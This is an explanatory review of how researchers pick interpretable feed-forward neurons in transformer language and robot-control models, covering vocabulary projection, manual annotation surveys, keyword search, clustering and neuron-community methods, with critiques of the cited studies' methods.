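# Manual and Automated Selection of Interpretable Neurons in Transformers

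## What is a transformer neuron, and when is it called interpretable?

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and almost all large language models today are transformers. Most have tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, the small units in their feed-forward layers, and the largest have millions. Some of these neurons seem to stand for one thing that a person can name, such as "breakfast" or "pronouns". Researchers hope to use such neurons to explain a model's behaviour, or to change it by turning a few of them up or down. To do either, they first have to choose which neurons to work with. In manual selection, a person reads the words that each neuron most promotes and keeps the neurons that make sense. In automated selection, an algorithm chooses the neurons, for example by grouping those with similar weights. Both methods depend on how a neuron works and on what "interpretable" means,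 and researchers use that word in at least two ways.

### From tokens to neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the early work on neurons used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model first looks up each input token's embedding, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version, the list has 768 entries.

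The embedding then goes through a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small), and each layer adds to it twice. An attention block adds information from other tokens. A feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP, then adds the result of a calculation on the current token's vector. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this total by an output matrix, which holds one vector per token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

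Neurons belong to the feed-forward block. The block has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function f between them. The first matrix holds n vectors k₁ … kₙ, and the block takes the dot product of each with the incoming state x and applies f. This gives n numbers, the activations. The block then multiplies the list of activations by the second matrix, and multiplying a list by a matrix is the same as adding up the matrix's vectors, each weighted by one number from the list. Leaving out constant terms:

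FFN(x) = f(k₁·x) v₁ + f(k₂·x) v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x) vₙ

Each term is one neuron. The key vector kᵢ determines which states activate the neuron, the activation f(kᵢ·x) is the strength of its response, and the value vector vᵢ is the direction it adds to the residual stream. The activation changes with each input token, but the value vector is fixed after training, so one can study it without running the model. The names "key" and "value" come from a comparison with a lookup table. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectures that each key captures a pattern in the input and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow.

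Some papers use "neuron" more loosely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to any single number in the output of any component. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to prefer the hidden units of the feed-forward block. Rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting the matrices around it to compensate gives exactly the same model, so its individual coordinates are not special. But the activations of the hidden units pass through f one at a time, so rotating them would change the output. This makes it plausible, though not guaranteed, that some concepts line up with neurons.

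Newer models complicate the activation. Llama, OLMo and Gemma use gated feed-forward layers, in which each neuron has two input vectors. For the common variant SwiGLU, Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write one neuron's contribution as

Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x) × w_out

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. Everything in front of w_out is still a single number, so the layer's output is still a sum of activations times value vectors. The sign is what changes. GPT-2's function f hardly dips below zero, whereas a gated neuron can have a large negative activation and so add the reverse of its value vector. If the gate product is 2 and the other product is −2, the activation is about −3.5. If both are −2, it comes out slightly positive, at about 0.5. A gated neuron therefore has four combinations of signs, and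 they need not go with the same kind of text.

### Vocabulary projection

A value vector has as many entries as the residual stream, so one can multiply it by the output matrix, as the model does with the final residual stream. This operation, called vocabulary projection, gives one score per token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the neuron's top tokens. It is closely related to the "logit lens", which *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes as applying the output matrix to the residual stream partway through the model. Unlike the logit lens, projecting a value vector doesn't require an input text.

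For example, suppose a toy model has two-dimensional vectors and four tokens, and one of its neurons has the value vector (2, 1). The token "up" has the output vector (1, 0.1), so its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.1. The other scores follow in the same way. The last two columns give the next-token probabilities if all four tokens start at 25% and the neuron then fires with an activation of 0.5 or −0.5.

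| Token | Output vector | Score | Probability at 0.5 | Probability at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | (1, 0.1) | 2.1 | 38% | 9% |
| Up | (0.9, 0.2) | 2.0 | 36% | 9% |
| left | (0, 1) | 1 | 22% | 15% |
| the | (−1, 0) | −2 | 5% | 67% |

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) derives the rule behind these probabilities. Adding a value vector with activation m multiplies each token's probability by e^(m × the token's score), and softmax then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Each token's score is fixed, while the activation depends on the input. When the activation is positive, tokens with higher scores gain proportionally more. A negative activation reverses this ranking, so the neuron in the table then promotes "the" most.

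Most people would call this an "up" neuron. Someone who notices that "left" also has a positive score might call it a neuron for directions, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which label is right.

The projection also ignores layer normalisation, the step in which GPT-2 rescales the residual stream. Geva and colleagues compared GPT-2's top 30 tokens with and without the rescaling and found an average overlap of 64.5%, against roughly zero between real value vectors and random ones. The projection doesn't account for how later layers process what a neuron adds, either. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a one-layer model, the projection captures a neuron's whole effect apart from the rescaling. In a deeper model it captures only the direct path to the output, so the top tokens are a first guess at what the neuron does.

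### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Geva and colleagues had annotators look at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each value vector and record any pattern that at least 4 of those tokens shared, either in meaning (mammals) or in grammar (past-tense verbs). Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied the same rule to robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They separated "semantic" patterns, such as words for mice and keyboards, from "non-semantic" ones that a shallow rule could explain, such as words that start with the same three letters.

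Elhage and colleagues judged neurons by the text that activates them. They showed evaluators about 20 snippets on which a neuron fired strongly, with the firing tokens in shades of red, and gave them one or two minutes. Evaluators marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In ordinary transformers, about 35% of neurons were marked interpretable.

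What a neuron responds to and what it writes are different properties, and the thresholds for calling them interpretable also differ widely. A value vector needs only four of 30 tokens (13%) to fit a pattern, so it can pass when the other 26 fit nothing, or when the tokens form two or three unrelated patterns. Even random vectors sometimes pass. The 80% rule requires much more agreement, but it applies only to what a neuron responds to, not to what it writes. Some neurons respond to and promote the same kind of text. Elhage and colleagues found one in a one-layer model that fires on text in base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) and promotes the sort of mixed-case fragments that base64 contains. For other neurons, the two differ but are still related. For example, a neuron in the last layer of a larger model fires on the token "st" and promotes "rag", which helps the model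 spell "stragglers".

A neuron's top tokens can also be a poor guide to what it does. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose value vector points almost exactly at "again" and a few similar tokens, which makes it look very easy to interpret. But in 67.7% of cases its gate product was positive and its other product negative, so the neuron lowered the score of "again", mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The activations with an obvious link to "again" occurred when both products were negative, about 17% of the time, and often on the word "once". A tool that shows only the strongest positive and negative activations would have missed them.

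Another weakness of both rules is that they consider only extremes. One uses thirty tokens, which are 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and the other uses only the strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their own activation measure, because a neuron that follows one pattern when it fires strongly may follow several when it fires weakly. A neuron that passes either rule is therefore better regarded as a promising candidate. The same reservation should apply to the term "feature neuron", which means a neuron that someone has chosen because it appears to stand for one nameable concept.

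### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues mention one in a vision model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. The problem seems especially severe in language models. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions spread across many neurons, with some interference between them. If that is right, many concepts have no neuron of their own for any selection method to find.

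A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around this. It is a separate network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, then tries to reconstruct the activations from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total size of the numbers in the list, so that only a few are active at a time. Each entry in the list is a "feature" with its own direction and is meant to stand for one concept. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the usual length of the list as 16 to 128 times the width of the residual stream. It also lists drawbacks, including features that never activate, imperfect reconstruction, and the resources needed to train an SAE for each layer.

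Neurons remain useful despite the development of SAEs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared feed-forward neurons and SAE features on the same benchmarks and found similar scores, with a small advantage for SAEs on some measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons were enough to account almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, and that SAE features did no better. This shows that the task needs few neurons, but not that each one is interpretable. Häon and colleagues chose neurons for their robot models because training an SAE takes a great deal of data, and robot data is scarce.

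### Selecting, describing and testing

Selecting, describing and testing neurons are separate tasks that are easy to confuse. Selecting means picking some of a model's neurons. Describing means putting into words what a neuron stands for. Testing means checking whether that description is true.

Selection can start from a concept ("find the neurons for *slow*") or from the general aim of finding neurons that a person can interpret. Description starts from a neuron and looks for a concept that fits it. Sajjad and colleagues call these "neuron search" and "concept search". A neuron found by searching for a concept may be poorly described by that concept. For an experiment on how high a robot arm lifts a toy, Häon and colleagues picked six neurons with "low" among their top tokens. One of the six has "high" in second place, and "high" and "low" alternate down most of its list. It was a reasonable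 neuron to select, but "low" would be a poor description of it, and "height" or "level" would be better.

Testing a description of a neuron requires evidence that wasn't used to write it. To test what the neuron responds to, researchers can use the description to predict where it will fire in new text, then compare the prediction with its actual activations. Ye and colleagues used a score of this type, in which a language model summarises the text that activates a neuron and then predicts its activations on other text. To test what the neuron causes, researchers can set its activation by hand while the model runs, which is called steering, and see whether the behaviour changes as the description implies. Thorough testing is slow. Elhage and colleagues cite work on a handful of curve-detecting neurons in a vision model, which took other researchers two papers and seven lines of evidence.

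Nobody can examine every neuron that closely, or even briefly. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in total. Häon and colleagues count 352,255 in OpenVLA, an open robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, which is nearly ten times as many. Language models of ordinary size today have far more. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives layer sizes that imply about 2.3 million neurons for Llama-3.1-70B and about 2.5 million for Mistral-Large. Elhage and colleagues allow at most two minutes for a first impression of a neuron. At two minutes each, one person would need about 76,000 hours, or about 38 years of full-time work, to look at every neuron in Llama-3.1-70B.

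## How are neurons chosen by reading their top tokens?

A large model has too many neurons for anyone to read them all, so people who select neurons by hand read only some of them. Some researchers read a random sample to estimate how many of the model's neurons make sense, which helps them decide whether reading top tokens is worthwhile in that model. Others want particular neurons to use, so they start from a concept such as "slow", search every neuron's top tokens for it, and read only the matches.

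### Surveying a random sample

For their survey, Geva and colleagues drew ten neurons at random from each layer of two models: GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. This gave them 120 neurons from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, or about 0.3% and 0.2% of each model's total. Graduate students in natural language processing numbered each pattern shared by at least four of a neuron's 30 top tokens, then marked each token with its pattern's number or left it blank. They also classified each pattern as semantic or syntactic and could add a short description.

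WikiLM had a third class, names, because names make up so much of its vocabulary. Its 267,744 tokens are whole words, many of them rare, so the researchers added a short definition beside each word, fetched automatically from the dictionary WordNet or from Wikipedia.

The paper includes one completed sheet, for a neuron in layer 6 of WikiLM. The annotator put 24 of the 30 tokens under "positions/directions", including "front", "aft", "upstream" and "northbound". They put three more ("Name", "surname" and "name") under "naming", although the rule was to ignore patterns of three tokens. They left "hind" blank even though it can mean "rear", perhaps because the definition beside it described a spotted fish.

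The table gives the share of top tokens that the annotators matched to a pattern. They read the top tokens of single neurons, random vectors, and the complete outputs of feed-forward layers.

| What the annotators read | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors of single neurons | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Complete layer outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Complete layer outputs, not counting patterns of stopwords or punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

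These percentages are shares of each neuron's top tokens, so 37% means that, on average, about 11 of a GPT-2 neuron's 30 top tokens belonged to a pattern. The share ranged across layers from about 20% to 65% in GPT-2 and from 40% to 70% in WikiLM. Geva and colleagues also report an average of 1.1 concepts per neuron in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM. They don't report how many neurons had no pattern at all, so we can't tell from these results what share of neurons are interpretable.

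### What the random vectors show

People can find patterns in almost any list of words. To see how much of their result was due to this tendency, Geva and colleagues made ten random vectors whose entries had the same average and spread as those of the real vectors, and projected them onto the vocabulary in the same way.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect some patterns in random vectors. If tokens a and b have output vectors e_a and e_b, then a value vector v gives them scores that differ by

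v·(e_a − e_b)

When two tokens have similar output vectors, this difference is small for most choices of v. Related words often have similar output vectors, so they tend to rise or fall together even when v is random. The make-up of the vocabulary also matters. The annotators found no semantic or syntactic patterns in WikiLM's random vectors, so the entire 22.7% must have come from names.

The gap between real and random vectors, 21 percentage points in GPT-2 and about 32 in WikiLM, is therefore better evidence than the raw percentages. The contrast is sharper for semantic patterns, which covered 24.9% of the real neurons' top tokens in GPT-2, against 4% for random vectors. Training has evidently given value vectors a structure that people can detect by reading their top tokens.

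However, this doesn't show that any particular label is right, and the control was small. The ten random vectors averaged about half a concept each, so the random figures depend on about five patterns per model. The paper also doesn't mention hiding from the annotators which vectors were random, and someone who knows that a list is random may look less hard for patterns in it.

Comparing single neurons with complete layer outputs, which add up many value vectors, tests whether single neurons are the right thing to read. Most of GPT-2's matches for layer outputs were stopwords (very common words such as "the") or punctuation, and the outputs look as readable as single neurons only when these are counted. Excluding them lowers the match rate for layer outputs to 11.8%, which is below the rate for random vectors, but barely changes the rate for single neurons. This supports reading neurons one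 at a time, because adding them together hides most of the patterns.

### Do human readers undercount?

Geva and colleagues think their figures are too low. Annotators found the task hard and took 8.5 minutes per vector on average, or about 40 hours for the 280 neurons. They saw the tokens without any context, and many tokens were rare words, fragments of words, or words with several meanings. Some patterns also require specialist knowledge to recognize. The paper's examples include European villages near rivers and negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that occur mainly in negative sentences.

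These are good reasons to think that annotators missed some patterns. But annotators also found patterns in the random vectors that training didn't put there, and nobody measured the size of either error. I would read the results differently if annotators had found almost no patterns in the random vectors.

The same difficulties make it risky to compare the two models. WikiLM may score higher because its neurons are easier to interpret, but its annotators also had whole words and definitions to work with. GPT-2's annotators had no definitions and often had to read fragments of words.

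### Repeating the survey on a robot model

Häon and colleagues used the same approach to ask whether training a model to control a robot erases the concepts it has already learned. They compared PaliGemma, a model that takes in images and text, with π0, a robot-control model built on top of it. They chose this pair over OpenVLA and its language model, Llama 2, because PaliGemma's larger vocabulary makes single tokens easier to interpret.

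Both models have 18 layers. Häon and colleagues picked ten neurons at random from each layer, or 180 per model, and applied the same four-in-30 rule. Instead of counting tokens, they classified whole neurons by whether the pattern was semantic or non-semantic, meaning a matter of the tokens' form alone. When a neuron had several patterns, the one containing the highest-ranked token decided the class. Some of their examples:

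| Model and layer | Some of the top tokens | Class | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma, 14 | mouse, keyboard, clavier | Semantic | Mice and keyboards |
| PaliGemma, 6 | NSCoder, ScopeManager | Non-semantic | Variable names with capitals inside |
| PaliGemma, 3 | strick, campa, laun, increa | None | |
| π0, 15 | tough, strength, strongest | Semantic | Strong |
| π0, 1 | Codes for robot movements | Non-semantic | Action tokens |

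Action tokens are rarely used vocabulary entries that developers reassign to stand for robot movements. They make it important to count semantic and non-semantic patterns separately. If a neuron promoted words for keyboards in PaliGemma but action tokens in π0, it would have a pattern in both models, so the total share of neurons with patterns would stay the same even though a concept had disappeared. Häon and colleagues found that both the total share and the semantic share were similar in the two models, and concluded that robot training leaves most of the organisation of concepts in place.

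That conclusion is plausible, but the survey could only have detected a fairly large change. If half of a model's neurons have semantic patterns, the share found in a random sample of 180 will typically be off by about 4 percentage points, and the difference between two such samples by about 5. With ten neurons sampled per layer, a single neuron changes a layer's result by 10 points.

The survey also did not compare its neurons with random vectors. This matters especially for names, because Häon and colleagues counted given names as a semantic pattern, and names were the only kind of pattern that random vectors produced in WikiLM. Their published example of a "given names" neuron has nine Spanish first names among its top ten tokens, which looks too specific to be chance, but weaker lists of names may have arisen by chance.

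### Agreement between readers

Neither Geva and colleagues nor Häon and colleagues report any measure of agreement between annotators, or say whether more than one person read each list. The usual check is to have two people label the same lists separately, then see how much more often they agree than they would by chance. Without this check, we don't know how much the results depend on who read the lists.

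The published examples suggest that readers could easily disagree. On the WikiLM sheet, about eight of the 24 tokens under "positions/directions", such as "preceded", "Past" and "Then", relate at least as much to time as to place. Another annotator might have recorded two concepts, which would change the label and the number of concepts but not the share of matched tokens. Häon and colleagues found no pattern in "strick", "campa", "laun" and "increa", but these look like the beginnings of "stricken", "campaign", "launch" and "increase". Someone else might have called them cut-off words, which would count as a non-semantic pattern.

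So the share of matched tokens probably varies less between readers than the number of concepts or their names do. But anyone choosing a feature neuron needs the name, since the goal is to find a neuron that stands for a particular concept.

### Searching for a concept

Searching for neurons with particular top tokens is much faster than surveying neurons. Geva and colleagues wanted neurons that would make GPT-2's text less toxic. They used a larger, 24-layer version of the model with 98,304 neurons, searched each neuron's top 30 tokens for words such as "safe" and "peace", and kept ten neurons whose lists seemed coherent. The search took less than five minutes.

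The survey took about 17 times as long per neuron, partly because the annotators had to think of a category for each list and mark every token. In a search, the person already has a category in mind and only needs to recognise it. They can also skip lists that don't contain the right words. Geva and colleagues took suitable neurons as they came across them, without trying to find the best ten.

The ten chosen neurons are varied, and all are in the second half of the model. One promotes "thank" and "apologies", another "transparency" and "disclosure", and a third "peaceful" and "calm". A fourth has a list that starts with "free", "fit" and "legal", and its theme is much less clear. The neurons have a common purpose more than a common concept. That was enough for this experiment, because turning them up reduced toxicity, but it would not be enough to show how GPT-2 represents safety.

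*LM-Debugger* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) is a free interactive tool for this kind of search. It treats each neuron's top tokens as a short document and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard text-search formula. BM25 favours documents that contain more of the search words, and gives extra weight to words that few documents contain. A person then reads the results and chooses neurons. For example, a search for "software", "developer" and "engineer" turned up two neurons with coherent lists, one in layer 10 and one in layer 17.

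To find neurons that promote praise or criticism, the researchers combined reading with an algorithm. They searched for words such as "superb" and "terrible", picked one neuron of each kind, and then added others that a clustering algorithm had placed in the same group. This gave them five or six neurons of each kind. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) keeps the keyword search in a newer tool that edits what models know and also works with more recent models such as Llama-3.1.

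### Counting keywords

Häon and colleagues describe the neurons in their tests on a physical robot arm as hand-selected, but a computer can do much of the procedure. They first chose keywords for each behaviour: "low" and "high" for the height of the arm, "slow" and "safe" for slow movement, and "fast" and "risk" for fast movement. They then counted the keywords among each neuron's top ten tokens and kept the six neurons with the highest counts. The procedure needs human judgement mostly for choosing the keywords. In their simulations, by contrast, they picked groups of 10 and 20 neurons for "fast" and "slow" by hand and give no counting rule.

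The choice of keywords had a large effect on which neurons were selected. Of the six neurons in the "slow" set, three mainly promote forms of "slow" and three mainly promote forms of "safe". The "fast" set has four neurons for "fast" and two for "risk". If the robot slows down when all six neurons in the "slow" set are turned up, we can't tell from the experiment whether the neurons for "slow" or those for "safe" were responsible.

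Counting also favours neurons that promote many forms of the same word. A model's vocabulary usually has separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter or a space in front. One neuron in the "low" set has a high count because its list is made up entirely of variants such as "low", "Low", "LOW" and "lower". A neuron that promoted "slow", "sluggish", "leisurely" and "unhurried" would get only one point for the keyword "slow", even though it covers more of the concept. The count also misses words in other languages. One neuron in the "high" set also promotes "yüksek" and "hoog", which mean "high" in Turkish and Dutch.

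One remedy is to use more keywords. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) repeats the method on π0.5, a successor to π0, with a robot that had to approach red or yellow packets of chips. The keywords included "crimson" and "scarlet" for red, and "gold" and "amber" for yellow. The researchers again chose six neurons for each concept, but these did not reliably send the robot towards the matching colour. Longer keyword lists can find neurons that a single keyword would miss, but they also bring in more double meanings. "Gold" can also mean the metal, so someone has to read the neuron's other top tokens to tell which is meant.

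### Removing the reader, or moving the reader to the end

Neurons can be selected without anyone reading their top tokens. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied models that guide a robot through a building by following written directions. They listed tokens for each concept and selected every neuron with at least one of those tokens in its top 20. Because this needs no annotators, they could apply it to whole layers of 18,944 neurons each.

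They used the rule partly to survey whole layers. Like Häon and colleagues, they wanted to know whether concepts survive further training, so they compared the navigation model DualVLN with Qwen2.5-VL, the general model it came from. In each layer, they counted the neurons that promote "forward", "left", "right", "stop" or arrow symbols. Neurons that promote the direction words remained in DualVLN, even though it had been trained to produce symbols instead. Counting every neuron in a layer avoids the sampling error of a ten-neuron survey, but it covers only the words on the list. One match in 20 is also weak evidence that a neuron stands for a concept, because nobody checks whether "left" means "departed" or "right" means "correct".

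In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) still relied on a human reader, but only after an algorithm had picked the candidates. The algorithm retrieved the five closest neurons for each of six direction words, such as "up" and "backward", which gives at most 30 candidates. The researchers then read the top 20 tokens of each candidate, discarded neurons with unrelated or conflicting meanings, and kept the ten most consistent. They don't give a rule for what counts as conflicting, so another reader might keep a different ten. For example, "up" and "down" in the same list could be a conflict or good evidence of a neuron for vertical movement. Babu and colleagues list the manual step as a limitation and hope to automate it.

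## What does grouping neurons by weights or activity reveal?

A keyword search finds only the concepts that someone thought to look for, and a small random sample can easily miss a pattern that involves few neurons. Clustering algorithms avoid both problems by dividing all of a model's neurons into groups of similar ones, without starting from a concept. The groups depend on what counts as similar, since two neurons can have value vectors that point in nearly the same direction without firing on the same text, and vice versa.

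### Merging similar value vectors

The usual way to compare value vectors is by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them. For vectors a and b with lengths |a| and |b|, it is

1 − (a·b) / (|a| × |b|)

This is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each vector in a cluster of its own. It merges the two closest clusters, then the next two, and stops when a chosen number of clusters is left. It also needs a rule for the distance between clusters that have several members, and a common choice is the average over all pairs. For example, here are the cosine distances between four toy value vectors, A = (2, 1), B = (6, 2), C = (1, 3) and D = (−2, −1):

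| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.29 | 2 |
| B | | 0.40 | 1.99 |
| C | | | 1.71 |

A and B merge first. Their average distance to C is 0.35, so C joins them next, and D joins last. Asking for three clusters gives {A, B}, {C} and {D}, and asking for two gives {A, B, C} and {D}.

Cosine distance ignores length, so it treats A and B as nearly identical even though B adds almost three times as much to the residual stream at the same activation. It also puts A and D as far apart as possible, because D is the reverse of A. Clustering by cosine distance would therefore separate neurons with these value vectors, even though in a model with gated neurons, a neuron with value vector D and a negative activation does the same thing as one with value vector A and a positive activation.

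### Ten thousand clusters in GPT-2

Geva and colleagues clustered all the value vectors of WikiLM and of the 24-layer GPT-2, mixing vectors from different layers. They tried five settings from 300 to 30,000 clusters per model and chose 10,000 after inspecting the results by hand. At that setting, clusters average about ten neurons in GPT-2 and between six and seven in WikiLM.

For each input, the researchers took the ten most influential neurons in each layer and measured how much each one raised or lowered the score of the token currently ranked first. Most effects were moderate, but a few were enormous, especially in the last layers. To explain these large effects, the researchers set a threshold of 10 points in either direction for GPT-2 and 5 for WikiLM. A rise of 10 points multiplies a token's probability by about 22,000 before softmax rescales it. They then counted how often each cluster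 appeared among the neurons beyond the threshold.

A small set of clusters explained the extreme effects. These clusters contain only 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors and 1.1% of WikiLM's, or roughly 1,700 and 700 neurons. Some consist of neurons in the upper layers that promote unlikely tokens, such as rare words, and the others of neurons from all layers that promote very common tokens, such as stopwords. Both kinds of cluster are active mostly when the input has three tokens or fewer, or when the next token is easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

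Geva and colleagues suggest that the neurons that promote rare words when the answer is obvious pass a finished prediction along without changing it. By the last layers, the next token is often already determined, and a rare word far down the ranking can gain a great deal without reaching the top.

A person reading single neurons would probably have missed this. At a rate of 1.7%, a sample of 120 neurons would contain about two. A list of rare words also looks like noise, so a reader would probably leave it unlabeled. A list of stopwords is easy to label, but one list doesn't indicate that similar neurons exist in every layer or that they fire on easy predictions. Stopword lists were also very rare among the single neurons in the earlier survey.

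Clustering alone did not find the pattern. Reading 10,000 clusters at the survey's pace of 8.5 minutes each would take about 1,400 hours. The researchers knew which clusters to read because they had also measured which neurons had extreme effects while the model ran. Clustering mainly helped by showing that these neurons fell into a few recognisable types.

### Grouping by response to one concept

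In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) grouped neurons by activation instead of by weights. They studied concepts such as hate speech and gender in the 36-layer GPT-2 large. They ran 2,000 example sentences through the model and averaged its last-layer states into a "concept vector". Then they fed this vector back in as if it were a word embedding and recorded each neuron's activation.

This gave them one number per neuron, and they used k-means to group the neurons by that number. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. They then picked the cluster whose neurons had the largest average effect on a list of target words, such as "he" and "father", and switched off all its neurons together.

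When each neuron has only one number, k-means cuts a line into segments, so the neurons in a cluster are similar only in that they respond about equally strongly to one input. A neuron that promotes "he" and one that promotes "tax" could easily end up together. Researchers name the cluster after the concept they started with, and they don't have to check whether its neurons have anything else in common.

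The results of switching off clusters are hard to interpret because the settings are labelled ambiguously. The model had to read a short biography and give more probability to masculine or feminine words, whichever matched the person. It was right 96.7% of the time when unmodified, 70.1% in a setting labelled "cluster of 2", and 13.3% in one labelled "cluster of 100". The labels could refer to the number of clusters or to the number of neurons switched off, though the discussion treats them as numbers of neurons.

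Kavuri and colleagues conclude that these neurons link gender to pronouns. But a model that had only lost this link would be right about half the time, because there are only two possible answers. A score of 13.3% would mean that the model usually picks the wrong gender, which the paper doesn't explain. The paper also doesn't compare these neurons with random groups of the same size, so some of the drop in score may come from switching off many active neurons at once.

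The researchers got much clearer results when they ranked neurons individually by how much more each one affected masculine words than feminine ones. Switching off the top 11 cut accuracy on men from 98.4% to 5.0%, while accuracy on women rose from 95.1% to 99.2%. A model that had lost its tendency to predict masculine words would be expected to show this pattern. At least in this experiment, clustering seems to have made the selection worse.

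### Groups that share neurons

Most clustering algorithms put each neuron in exactly one group. That is a poor fit for polysemantic neurons, which may belong in several. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, allow groups to overlap by using semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They record the activations of one layer in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token of text, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

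A ≈ ZY

Each of the k columns of Z is a group, or "feature", that gives every neuron a weight. Y shows how much of each feature is present in each token. For example, the activations on "Saturday" might be roughly twice a "day of the week" feature plus half a "weekend" feature. The entries of Y can't be negative, so features can be added but not subtracted. The weights in Z can be negative, because activations can be too.

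The algorithm starts with random numbers and alternates between improving Z and Y. In each feature, it keeps only the largest 1% of neuron weights and sets the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this leaves about 143 neurons per feature. The researchers set k themselves, at values from 100 to 400.

GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, named each feature by describing what its most activating texts had in common. The model then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. On average, more than 75% of features matched the fitting sentences better than the others. This test is easy to pass because a tiny difference is enough, but it uses text that played no part in forming the features.

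In the more demanding steering test, Shafran and colleagues gave the model the words "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model continued the sentence. They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations each, for a total of 112 continuations per feature. GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and, separately, on fluency, and the researchers kept the best result for each feature. They compared the method with SAEs and with difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activity on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a known concept.

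The factorised features beat SAE features in every layer tested of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and often matched or beat difference-in-means, which is a good result for a method that uses no labels. But the absolute scores were low. On a combined measure of concept and fluency with a maximum of 2, the Llama features averaged 0.10 in the first layer, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last. In later layers, the descriptions came from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses most, so it is less surprising that amplifying the feature produced text that matched the description. This applied to all the methods, so it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

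The best argument for overlapping groups comes from the features for the days of the week in GPT-2 large. The seven features shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised Monday's score by 2.0 points and lowered the other six. An algorithm that puts each neuron in only one group would have to put the core in a single day's group or in a group separate from all seven days.

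The main doubt about the method is scale. Shafran and colleagues built their training text from 200 generated sentences about 20 concepts, so the method could find only what those sentences contained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs are still limited. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) has nonetheless put the method to practical use, applying it layer by layer to find the neurons for a concept, then editing their weights to erase the concept from the model.

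### Networks of neurons

Another approach is to treat neurons as points in a network and look for communities, which are sets of points with many links to each other and few to the rest. Early experiments linked a neuron to a token if the neuron was important when the model processed that token, then linked neurons that shared tokens. The standard Louvain algorithm split the resulting network of neurons into communities, without needing their number in advance. Each community could be labelled with the tokens that had the strongest total links to its neurons.

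Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) took this much further in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran ten million pieces of text through Llama-3.1-8B and estimated which five neurons in each layer most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together in these lists far more often than expected by chance, then used Leiden, a successor to Louvain, to find communities. This method groups neurons that influence the same predictions, so neurons with quite different value vectors can be in the same community.

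One community consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six changed the probability of the model's first choice by 42 percentage points on average. Removing the other neurons in those layers, 86,006 in total, changed it by only 8 points when these six were kept along with four that rank among the most influential for more than 20% of all texts. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the others compensated, so testing them one at a time could miss their importance.

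Such communities explain only part of what the model does. On new text, Shilov and colleagues found a community that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, compared with 3% for random groups.

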